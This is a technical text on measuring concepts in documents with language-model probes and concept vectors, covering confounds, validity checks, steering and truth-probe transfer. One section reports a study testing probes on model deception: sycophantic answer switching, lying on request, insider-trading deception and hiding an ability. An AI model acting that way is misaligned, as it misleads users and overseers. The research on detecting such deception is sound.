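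Averaging standardised scores over k such prompts raises the reliability to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching 0.80 takes four prompts if r = 0.5 and ten if r = 0.3. A researcher can estimate r from a few hundred documents before scoring the whole collection. Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between prompts, so if mentions of inflation distort the scores from every prompt, they also distort the average.

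### What to fix and report

Another researcher needs the following settings to reproduce a score.

- **Model:** the exact version, the numerical precision and any chat formatting.
- **Prompts:** the full wording for building the vector and for scoring, including line breaks and the words after the text.
- **Building texts:** the texts themselves or the rule for selecting them, their number, and any labels.
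- **Vector:** the construction method, including any centring, scaling or penalty, and how the researcher chose its sign.
- **Layer:** which layer or layers, how the researcher chose them, and on which texts.
- **Tokens:** the position or pooling rule, and any tokens left out.
- **Documents:** any spelling correction, the maximum length, and how the researcher divided longer texts.
- **Score:** dot product, projection or cosine, and the mean and standard deviation used to standardise it.

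Researchers should choose the prompt, layer and token before they look at the relationship they want to study. Otherwise they can try prompts and layers until the hawkishness score predicts bond yields, perhaps without noticing. Even Noël, who was studying this kind of freedom, once changed a cut-off after seeing a result, and the change reversed a conclusion. Noël disclosed this and went back to a test with the original cut-off.

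Fixing one prompt in advance prevents the researcher from choosing a prompt for its results, but it doesn't show how much the result depends on that prompt. To show this, the researcher can write several prompts at the start, run the final regression once with each prompt's scores, and publish all the coefficients.

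## Whether the score follows the concept or something that goes with it

Central bankers who want higher interest rates tend to talk about inflation more than those who want lower ones. A vector built from their speeches could therefore point partly towards hawkishness and partly towards talk of inflation, and its scores would still separate hawkish speeches from dovish ones. The sceptics' main objection to concept vectors is that they may mix attributes in this way. The usual evidence for a score, a high AUROC on labelled texts, can't show whether the score measures the concept alone or a mixture of the concept and a correlated attribute.

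### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that a test needs evidence that it agrees with independent ways of measuring the same trait (convergent evidence) and that it doesn't agree too closely with measures of different traits (discriminant evidence).

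Campbell and Fiske re-examined a study from the 1930s in which schoolchildren judged one another's character and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the test. The ratings depended more on how the researchers had collected them than on courtesy. Campbell and Fiske call this effect of the collection method "method variance".

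A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with something else. The three parts of a social intelligence test correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at least as strongly (0.31 to 0.48) with the matching part of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

To apply this to concept vectors, a researcher needs at least two concepts and two methods. Suppose the researcher measures hawkishness and pessimism in the same speeches, once with concept vectors and once with human raters, and gets these correlations.

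| | Hawkishness, vector | Pessimism, vector | Hawkishness, raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism, vector | 0.7 | | |
| Hawkishness, raters | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Pessimism, raters | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Each vector's scores correlate with the raters' scores at 0.6, which is good convergent evidence. But the two vectors' scores correlate with each other at 0.7, although the raters see little connection between the two concepts. Both vectors probably also pick up something else, such as the general tone of the speech. The two correlations of 0.6 alone would not have shown this.

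### Two scores with the same AUROC

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses two simple scores to show why AUROC can't detect the problem. T is 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and N is defined the same way for the food. One score equals T, and the other equals T + 0.5N.

| Review | T | N | Score T | Score T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
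| Bad service, good food | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores put every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. If the restaurant hires a better cook and the service stays bad, the first score stays at 0 but the second rises to 0.5, half the average gap between good and bad service. The same happens with any weight on N between 0 and 1.

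The difference matters when someone uses the scores in a regression. If the four kinds of review are equally common, the second score correlates with food quality at 0.45, although food and service are unrelated in this collection. A researcher might then find that the "service" score predicts which restaurants survive, even if survival depends only on the food.

### Editing one attribute at a time

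Klein tested how large the problem is in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the four settings had a target and a correlated attribute, which Klein calls a nuisance. In the main runs, the attribute matched the target in 90 per cent of the training texts. For example, 90 per cent of the reviews that praised the service also praised the food.

For each model and setting, Klein built 70 ordinary linear scores from mean-pooled hidden states at seven layers. They included mean differences, logistic regressions with different penalties, and partial least squares, which predicts the label from a few directions that vary with it. Klein then used test texts edited to change only the correlated attribute. Crowd workers edited the restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food but not of the service. A language model swapped names and pronouns in the biographies, and reworded the Amazon reviews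 to add or remove a negation or a first-person word such as "I".

The sensitivity of a score is its average change under these edits, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits did not shift the score on average, and 1 means they shifted it as much as a change in the target would. The table includes only scores whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best AUROC, within a margin of 0.01.

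| Target | Correlated attribute | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

With some of the Qwen vectors, rewriting what a review said about the food moved its service score 83 per cent of the way from one class to the other. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, had a median effect of 0.01 to 0.06, so changes in wording alone don't explain the shift.

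The problem also appears without any edits. When food and service disagreed, AUROC fell to between 0.44 and 0.69 for the Qwen service scores that had been within 0.01 of the best (0.966). In another test, Klein trained toxicity scores on a set of comments where the toxic ones usually mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. More than half the time, the most accurate scores ranked harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

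Choosing the score with the highest AUROC doesn't solve this, because the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings and models. Convergent evidence didn't help either, because edits that changed the service moved all the near-best service scores by about the full gap (0.84 to 1.19), whether their sensitivity to food was near zero or as high as 0.89.

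### Balanced training texts

Klein repeated the experiment with weaker correlations in the training texts. These are the ranges for Qwen, this time for all scores whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best.

| Training texts where the attribute matches the target | Food | Gender | First person | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.46 to 0.89 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
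| 50% (balanced) | 0.02 to 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.05 | −0.01 to 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.00 |

Balancing the texts removed most of the effect. Food edits still shifted individual reviews' service scores up or down by a median of 0.25, but these changes largely cancelled out.

The best AUROC for service fell from 0.966 to 0.924 with balanced texts, but balancing didn't necessarily make the scores worse. Klein tested each score on texts with the same correlation as its training texts, so information about the food could help predict the service only when the texts were unbalanced.

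The top row of the table, which has the largest figures, is realistic for gender, since 85 per cent of surgeons in the original biographies are men and 91 per cent of nurses are women. Food and service match in only 73 to 80 per cent of the original restaurant reviews, which is closer to the middle row.

An attribute that doesn't naturally go with the concept can affect the score more than one that does. Negation appears in 64 per cent of negative Amazon reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while first-person words appear in 66 and 68 per cent. When Klein selected training texts so that each attribute matched the target 90 per cent of the time, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

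Part of that gap is misleading. Removing a negation can sharpen an opinion, as when "not good" becomes "bad", and this pushes the score the other way. The increases over balanced training are closer, at 0.11 to 0.16 for first person and 0.09 to 0.11 for negation. Either way, the training sample determined how much the scores relied on the attribute. A researcher who labels a few hundred speeches therefore has to check what else correlates with hawkishness in them. If most of the hawkish speeches came from one unusually formal speaker, formality could end up in the vector.

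### How good the edits were

These results depend on edits that change only one attribute, which are hard to write. Klein had two language models judge each pair of texts without telling them which text was the edit, and kept only the pairs that both models accepted. Both accepted 93 per cent of the gender swaps but only 41 per cent of the food edits, even though people had written the food edits. The range of 0.54 to 0.83 for food therefore comes from just 86 pairs.

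The judges agreed with each other only poorly to moderately. But when Klein planted serious errors in accepted edits, such as reversed opinions, changed occupations or garbled text, both judges missed at most 10 per cent of them. Crowd workers had also labelled the edited restaurant reviews, and by their labels 94 per cent of the accepted pairs were correct. No humans checked the edits in the other settings. Two further language models judged 12 to 22 per cent of a sample of the accepted negation edits to be faulty, so the small negation figures are the least certain.

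The filter affects the size of the food effect more than the ranking of the scores. Near-best scores on the restaurant reviews had sensitivities of 0.41 to 1.15 across the two models without the filter, and 0.26 to 0.89 with it. Klein tested only linear scores from two models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models might separate food from service more cleanly.

### Selecting a better score

Since equally accurate scores differ so much, a researcher can choose among them. Klein's most reliable rule uses a development set with labels for the correlated attribute. The researcher picks the score with the highest AUROC on only the texts where the attribute and the target disagree, such as reviews that praise the service and criticise the food. This requires extra labels but no edited texts.

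Klein also tried removing the attribute before fitting the probe. This method compares reviews that express the same opinion of the service but different opinions of the food, finds the direction in which their hidden states differ, and projects it out. The emotion-vector procedure removes neutral variation in a similar way. The table shows the sensitivity of the selected score, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

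| Correlated attribute | Highest overall AUROC | Highest AUROC where they disagree | Same rule, with attribute-removed probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| First person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |

AUROC dropped by at most 0.012 on average with the ordinary scores, and by at most 0.007 with the attribute-removed probes included. The average drop was larger for toxicity, at up to 0.018 and 0.036 respectively. Selection improved the service scores, but a food edit still moved Qwen's selected score by a third of the gap.

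The rule can also select a score that measures the wrong concept. If the selection texts include only reviews that praise the food and criticize the service, or the reverse, a score that measures bad food will rank the reviews perfectly by service. A researcher should therefore check that the selected score still has a high AUROC on all the texts.

### Training a probe without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can perform using only attributes that correlate with a concept. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as "horse" and "car". For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe to recognise pictures without the object that the first probe had wrongly classified as having it.

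The second probe could detect horses even though its training set contained none. Averaged over the concepts, its accuracy was 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the ordinary probe and 50 per cent for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. Pictures generated to match the car direction contained roads and vegetation.

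The two probes were bound to be somewhat similar, because the second was trained on pictures that the first got wrong. Fifty pictures of each kind is also a very small sample for a probe with no penalty on its weights. The result still shows that a probe can do well above chance by recognising the scenes in which an object usually appears. To run the same test on text, a researcher could collect dovish speeches that score as hawkish, train a second probe to tell them from other dovish speeches, and see how well it detects real hawkishness.

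### What matched pairs cancel and what they leave in

Matched texts are one way to balance a training set. They balance whatever the two texts in each pair share, such as topic and length. But an attribute that always changes with the pole stays in the vector, however many pairs there are.

Some sensitivity can remain even when an attribute is perfectly balanced. Klein illustrates this with simulated hidden states of the form

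h = Tu + Nv + noise,

where u is the direction for the target, v is the direction for the correlated attribute, and both have length 1. Let c be the cosine between them, and ρ the share of training texts in which the attribute matches the target. With equal numbers of texts in each class, the mean difference is

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v.

Changing N moves the score by w · v, and changing T moves it by w · u. The sensitivity is therefore

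(c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

| | Balanced (ρ = 0.5) | Correlated (ρ = 0.9) | Always together (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap (c = 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Strong overlap (c = 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1 |

Balancing solves the problem only in the top row. If the model represents praise for food and praise for service in similar directions, a mean difference computed from perfectly balanced training data still responds strongly to food. In Klein's simulation, increasing the overlap raised the sensitivity by more than 0.8 with balanced training, while the AUROC of the ordinary scores changed by at most 0.03.

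Directions in real hidden states can overlap this much. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83. The vectors for warmth and empathy in Feature Stories overlap even more, so careful pairing alone would not have separated their scores.

A probe can do better here, because it can learn to subtract the effect of the food. Klein chose a logistic probe by its AUROC on balanced development reviews, and its food sensitivity was 0.13 with Qwen and about zero with Gemma. If there are enough matched texts, this is a good reason to fit a probe to them instead of only taking their mean difference.

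### A protocol for checking a measure

Researchers rarely report this kind of evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that measure social concepts in text, such as political bias or hate. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability, but only one fully showed that its measure agreed with an independent measure of the same concept. None fully showed that its measure was distinct from attributes such as topic, style and length, though 11 had partial evidence. Independent coders did not check the ratings, so the exact counts could change, but the gap between evidence of reliability and evidence of distinctness is large.

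Li and colleagues propose a Construct Validity Protocol with three phases. The researcher first defines the concept, lists the attributes that might be confused with it, and collects clear high, low and borderline examples. The second phase is to design the measure so that it depends less on those attributes. The third is to report the results on a set of "validity cards":

- **Stability:** how much the scores change with another model, prompt or pooling rule.
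- **Convergent evidence:** how well they agree with an independent measure, such as expert ratings.
- **Discriminant and incremental evidence:** how well topic, style and length predict the score, and whether the score predicts human labels better than those attributes do alone.
- **Known groups:** whether the score separates the clear examples from the first phase.
- **Prediction:** whether it predicts outcomes that the concept should affect, and fails to predict ones that it shouldn't.

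They tried two of the cards on a measure of gratitude in Reddit comments, built from sentence embeddings. Length and style explained 2 per cent of the variation in the scores, while a summary of each comment's vocabulary, which they used to represent topic, explained 78 per cent. Adding the score to these attributes raised the AUROC for predicting human labels of gratitude from 0.966 to 0.983.

The 78 per cent is less alarming than it looks because people express gratitude with words like "thanks", and the highest-scoring comments were "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". The vocabulary summary would pick up those words too, so it measured gratitude as well as topic. A regression can't separate gratitude from topic when the same words convey both. Klein's test edits the text, which can separate them at least in principle, so it is more informative for concepts with a distinctive vocabulary.

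Li and colleagues also propose correcting the scores with a method called Counterfactual Neutralization. A language model rewrites each document to remove the concept and keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewrite's score from the original's. Suppose the score is T + 0.5N, where T is hawkishness and N is talk about inflation, and a speech with T = 1 and N = 1 scores 1.5. A rewrite that removes only the hawkishness scores 0.5, so the difference is 1, which matches the speech's hawkishness. If the rewrite also removes the talk about inflation, it scores 0, and the difference is 1.5, the same as the uncorrected score.

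The correction therefore fails if the rewriting model mixes up the same two things as the concept vector. Li and colleagues did not test for this. Klein's judges rejected more than half of the human edits that were meant to change only one aspect of a short review, so neutral rewrites of long speeches would need careful checking. The correction also requires rewriting every document, while Klein's approach needs only enough edits to test the vector.

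### Whether steering supports a score

Some researchers use steering as a different kind of evidence. If adding the vector makes the model's text more hawkish, they conclude that the vector represents hawkishness. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading a concept and steering with it make a stronger test together than either does alone.

That is reasonable for claims about how the model works. But a vector that mixes hawkishness with pessimism could pass both parts of the test. Its scores would separate hawkish speeches from dovish ones, and adding it would make the model's text more hawkish and gloomier. A judge who rated only the hawkishness would record a success. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that successful steering shows that a vector can control the output, but not that the vector is the model's own variable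 for the concept.

Failure to steer is also weak evidence against a score. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in a model's hidden states that represented its estimate of how expert its audience was, but pushing the states along that direction didn't change the model's answers as expected. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists similar gaps in several domains and cites one report of a concept that researchers could steer but not read. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), limiting probes to directions with a large effect on later computation made them much better at steering but lowered their median accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. The unrestricted probes evidently used some information that had little effect on what the model wrote. If that information is about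 a speech's hawkishness, someone scoring speeches has no reason to discard it.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions running from a probe's direction to the plain mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for scoring was. Much of the reason is geometric. For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe directions had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so most of a push along them moved the activations in other directions.

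How well a direction steers also depends on the texts used to build it. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker first built the directions from the opening 120 words of each review but steered with a shorter prompt. A direction near the best one for scoring steered 76 to 100 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. When they built the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the figure fell to between 22 and 54 per cent, although the best AUROC remained above 0.94.

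A document's score also depends on pooling, which a steering test doesn't involve. Sadeghi and Becker compared three ways of scoring held-out texts.

| Concept | AUROC, last token | Change with the highest token score | Change with averaged hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.957 to 0.969 | −0.051 to −0.101 | −0.007 to −0.016 |
| Sentiment | 0.968 to 0.983 | −0.043 to −0.078 | +0.006 to +0.015 |

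Taking the highest token score was significantly worse for both concepts in all three models. Averaging was slightly better for sentiment, but not significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The test put the highest-score rule at a disadvantage because its directions still came from last-token states, whereas the researchers computed new ones for averaging. The results show that a vector can lose up to 0.10 in AUROC when applied to tokens it wasn't built for, which no steering result would have revealed. They don't show that taking the highest score is a bad rule in general.

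Steering could help show whether the vector captures hawkishness or something that goes with it, if researchers looked for side effects. They could add the hawkishness vector to the model's activations as it writes, then rate the text for pessimism, formality and length as well as hawkishness. If the text also became much gloomier, the vector might be partly capturing pessimism. Editing the documents is still a more direct test of how the vector scores them.

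### How much careful construction can fix

One can accept most of this criticism and still use concept vectors. Klein explicitly rejects the conclusion that probes are invalid. In the experiments, balancing the training texts removed most of the systematic effect in three of the four settings and much of it in the fourth. Where balancing isn't possible, selecting scores on texts where the attribute and the target disagree reduced the problem but lowered AUROC by about 0.01. Other methods may have the same weakness. A model asked to rate the service in a review could also be influenced by praise for the food, though Klein didn't test this.

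For hawkishness, a researcher might name talk of inflation as the main correlated attribute and proceed as follows.

1. Collect or write training speeches in four equal groups: hawkish and dovish, each with much and little talk of inflation.
2. Fit several probes, and choose one that has a high AUROC overall and also on the groups where stance and talk of inflation disagree.
3. Edit about 100 other speeches to add or remove talk of inflation without changing the stance, and have people check the edits.
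4. Report the average change in the score as a share of the gap between hawkish and dovish speeches.

If some sensitivity remains, the researcher can often correct for it in the analysis. Suppose bond yields equal bT + dN, where T is hawkishness and N is talk of inflation, and the available score is s = T + 0.5N. Substituting T = s − 0.5N gives

yield = bs + (d − 0.5b)N.

A regression that includes both the score and a separate measure of N therefore still gives the right coefficient b for hawkishness. This works only if the measure of N is accurate and the effects are roughly linear, but counting references to inflation is much easier than measuring hawkishness.

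The approach assumes that the attribute is separate from the concept. LLM-Measure's definition of "hawkish" includes concern about inflation, so removing that concern from a speech also makes it less hawkish by that definition. Klein had the same problem with toxicity. Replacing the group named in a comment often changed what the comment claimed, and the judges rejected most of those edits. Researchers have to decide what belongs to the concept before they can test whether the score follows something else.

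Sceptics can still object that these checks cover only the attributes someone has thought of. Klein examined one at a time, and a full grid for hawkishness and five other attributes would have 64 groups of speeches. Reading the errors can help researchers find attributes worth testing. If the dovish speeches with the highest scores are all about oil prices, or all come from the same speaker, the researcher knows to balance topic or speaker next.

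## Whether a direction holds on new topics and kinds of text

A vector that ranks central-bank speeches correctly may fail on newspaper columns or on speeches from the 1980s. The model might represent hawkishness differently in different kinds of text, or the vector might rely on something that accompanies hawkishness only in the training speeches, as happened with the scores that mixed up service and food. The vectors in Feature Stories carried over almost perfectly to new languages and genres, but language models had written all those stories using the same procedure.

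Researchers have tested transfer most thoroughly for truthfulness, a convenient concept because statements on almost any topic can be true or false and the labels are easy to check.

### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple true and false statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative sizes of numbers. They trained probes on Llama 2 models using one topic and tested them on the others. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95 per cent accurate on the statements about Spanish words. The two topics share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have found something more general than particular words.

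The truth probes were detecting more than the probability of the text, although true sentences are often more predictable than false ones. For the city statements, the correlation between truth and the text's log probability was 0.85. For the same statements with "not" added, it was −0.63, because the model gives a high probability to the false ending "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. It distinguished true from false statements accurately on some sets where truth and probability agree, but did worse than guessing on others where they conflict.

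Probes transferred better when the training set included pairs of opposite statements, such as the same sentence with and without "not". Someone building a hawkishness probe could include sentences like "There is no case for raising rates", so that the words "raising rates" don't predict the label.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for the shared direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts the next words better if it represents whether the text so far is true. A one-layer toy model trained on such text first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line. Hawkish remarks also tend to appear near each other, so a similar process might produce a hawkish direction, but the study covers only truth.

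All the statements in the 2023 work were simple and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

### Where truth probes fail

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* covers a much wider range of material.

| Kind of text | What the probe has to separate |
|---|---|
| Definitional | True and false definitions, such as how many sides a triangle has |
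| Empirical | True and false facts about the world |
| Logical | Correct and incorrect inferences |
| Fictional | Correct and incorrect claims about invented worlds, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien |
| Ethical | Correct and incorrect verdicts on whether an action is wrong |
| Sycophantic lying | Answers the model changed to agree with a user, and answers it kept |
| Expectation-inverted lying | True and false statements after a request to pretend to be dishonest |
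| Three earlier honesty tests | Honest and deceptive answers about insider trading, in role-play, and when hiding an ability |

Each of the first four sets has about 1,200 statements, half of them true. The sycophancy set uses science and mathematics questions. The model first answers a question without context, then again after a user with an impressive CV suggests an answer. The researchers count a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Llama 3.3 70B switched only 8.5 per cent of the time.

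The main probe was a logistic regression on that model's hidden states at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the statement or answer. Within each domain, it had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions reached 0.99 on empirical facts. The researchers chose the layer and type of probe to transfer well among these five kinds, so the results may be slightly too high.

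The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer also failed in the other direction. A sycophancy probe scored only 0.60 on definitions, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance.

The low figures for expectation-inverted lying depend on how the researchers defined a lie. Because the user has asked for falsehoods, the researchers count a true statement as the dishonest one. The AUROC on this set would therefore be 0 for a probe that perfectly detected literal truth and 1 for a probe that perfectly detected whether the model did as it was asked, and a result near 0.5 matches neither.

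The researchers partly attribute the failure on sycophancy to post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot. Probes trained on four kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version. But in two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights, so the evidence for this explanation depends partly on the probe's settings.

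### One shared direction or several added together

A probe trained on all the domains at once worked well on each one, including both kinds of lying. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists even where probes trained on single domains fail to find it.

A probe trained on several kinds of text together can succeed even if they share no direction. Suppose hawkish and dovish speeches differ only in the first coordinate of their hidden states, newspaper columns only in the second, and letters only in the third. A probe trained on speeches has the direction (1, 0, 0), which gives every newspaper column the same score. Training on speeches and columns together gives (1, 1, 0), which separates hawkish from dovish text perfectly in both but still gives every letter the same score.

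To look for directions of different kinds, the researchers fitted a probe to all the domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and fitted another. The first direction was 85 per cent accurate on logical statements and up to 100 per cent elsewhere. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the rest. They hypothesise that general, partly shared and specialised directions all exist in the same model, and suggest that the general ones may be sums of specialised ones, as in the example above.

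In document scoring, the difference matters mainly for new kinds of text. A shared direction might work on them, but there is no reason to expect that a sum of directions for speeches and columns would. The researchers recommend training on the most varied data available, and warn that the probe may still miss new kinds of deception.

The weighted cosine described earlier predicts transfer between these domains almost perfectly, but computing it still requires labelled text from the new domain, because it compares the probe with one trained on that domain.

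Transfer can also fail within a single topic if the new text requires more reasoning. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities. Its AUROC fell to 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained the answer, but the first probe's direction missed it. A hawkishness vector could have a similar problem. If it is built from sentences that state the conclusion, such as "Rates must rise", it may not register sentences that leave the reader to infer it, such as "Unemployment is well below its sustainable level".

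### Valid arguments and believable conclusions

A direction can also fail on new text because it overlaps with another concept. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if the conclusion is false. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming canines exist, but its conclusion is absurd.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on 1,280 arguments of this type. Half had true conclusions, which the paper calls plausible, and half had false ones. The table shows how often two of the models judged validity correctly when answering immediately, and how often one of them did after reasoning step by step.

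| Argument | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen2.5 32B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 61% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 68% | 91% | 87% |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98% | 97% | 100% |

People also accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe. To see whether the hidden states reflect this bias, the researchers computed one mean-difference vector for validity and another for plausibility. In these two models, the cosine between the vectors averaged about 0.5 to 0.6. The cosine between the validity vector and vectors for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request is harmless, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, the bias was stronger when the cosine between validity and plausibility was higher. Adding the plausibility vector to the hidden states also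 changed the models' verdicts on validity.

Part of this overlap may arise because the researchers built the vectors by grouping the arguments according to the model's own verdicts, not the correct answers. The accuracies in the table imply that about 69 per cent of the arguments Qwen2.5 called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with about 35 per cent of those it called invalid. The mean difference between these groups would include some plausibility even if the model represented validity and plausibility at right angles. A more biased model would also have less balanced groups, which could produce the correlation between bias and cosine.

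Step-by-step reasoning made the verdicts much more accurate, so the groups were nearly balanced, but the cosine did not change significantly. This suggests that the overlap is not only a side effect of the grouping. The overlap also can't fully explain the bias, since reasoning greatly reduced the bias.

Such a vector would probably give newspaper editorials higher scores for logic when their conclusions are believable. In a comparison of mainstream and fringe newspapers, a difference in plausibility could then look like a difference in logic. Balancing the training texts, as with service and food, should reduce the problem if the texts are labeled with the correct answers rather than the model's verdicts.

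### Four political scales instead of one

Political text has a similar problem, because "left" and "right" each combine several positions. A party can be nationalist on immigration and favour redistribution. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the single left-right axis with four scales. They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about each, roughly 10,000 in total. Because the left- and right-leaning statements were about the same headlines, a vector couldn't separate them by topic alone.

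Concept vectors were computed with three methods in eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models, in per cent, on held-out statements, using the best layer for each model and scale.

| Scale, from left to right | Mean difference | PCA direction | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: equality to market | 75 to 97 | 50 to 94 | 95 to 99 |
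| Diplomatic: global to national | 51 to 98 | 51 to 94 | 96 to 99 |
| Civil: liberty to authority | 55 to 87 | 50 to 79 | 85 to 92 |
| Society: progress to tradition | 62 to 90 | 50 to 81 | 91 to 97 |

The probe was the most accurate method for every model and scale. PCA was often close to guessing, which the researchers attribute to the fact that it doesn't use labels. Civil questions were the hardest for the probe in all eight models, and governance was similarly the hardest topic in the ESG study.

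Hu and colleagues also tested their probes on statements based on two online political questionnaires. In Llama 3 8B, the probes for the four scales remained accurate, while a probe trained on a single left–right axis did worse. This supports using separate scales, but the new material was fairly close to the training data. GPT-4o had written the training statements using concepts from one of the questionnaires, and the other questionnaire came from the website that supplied the headlines. Both tests also used short, explicit opinions. A parliamentary speech that praises a policy while conceding its drawbacks would be much harder to score.

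The headlines were mostly about the United States, and the researchers suspect this affects the vectors. They give the example of universal public healthcare, which is ordinary policy in some European countries but a left-wing position in American politics. A vector made from these headlines might therefore place a European conservative too far to the left.

### Whose view the score reflects

Hu and colleagues describe their vectors as detecting a model's internal political opinions, but their labels record which side each statement takes. A probe can learn to recognise a right-wing statement whether or not the model agrees with it. A score might follow at least four different things, and they come apart in a sentence like this:

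"The governor, alarmed by inflation, says that rates must rise at once, which is nonsense."

| What the score may follow | In this sentence | An edit to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The topic | Interest rates | Make the dispute about school meals |
| The author's stance | Against a rise | Replace "nonsense" with "quite right" |
| The state or view of a person in the text | Alarmed and in favour of a rise | Replace "alarmed by" with "relaxed about", and "must rise" with "can wait" |
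| The model's own judgement | Depends on the model | Add beforehand that inflation has reached 12 per cent |

Pooling affects which of these the score reflects. Most of the tokens come before "nonsense", so an average over all tokens will probably reflect the governor, while the last token's state could reflect the author.

What a vector detects also depends on the texts used to build it. Emotion vectors come from stories about characters with a given feeling, so they are more likely to detect the alarm of a governor described in a column than the contempt of the columnist. In the validity study, the vectors separated arguments according to the model's own verdicts, so they measure the model's judgement of an argument at least as much as the argument itself.

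Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model playing a character also judges the character's beliefs to be true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, then used a truth probe to score false claims the character would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After training on 300 answers in character, the model almost always presented itself as the person, but the score for claims from the character's era rose by only 0.05, to 0.43.

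The claims must therefore have scored about 0.38 before the training, well above the average falsehood, possibly because the probe partly detects what people have commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark had left that possibility open. The character's views also had some influence. Playing a role lowered the scores of false claims in general, but less so for claims the character would have accepted.

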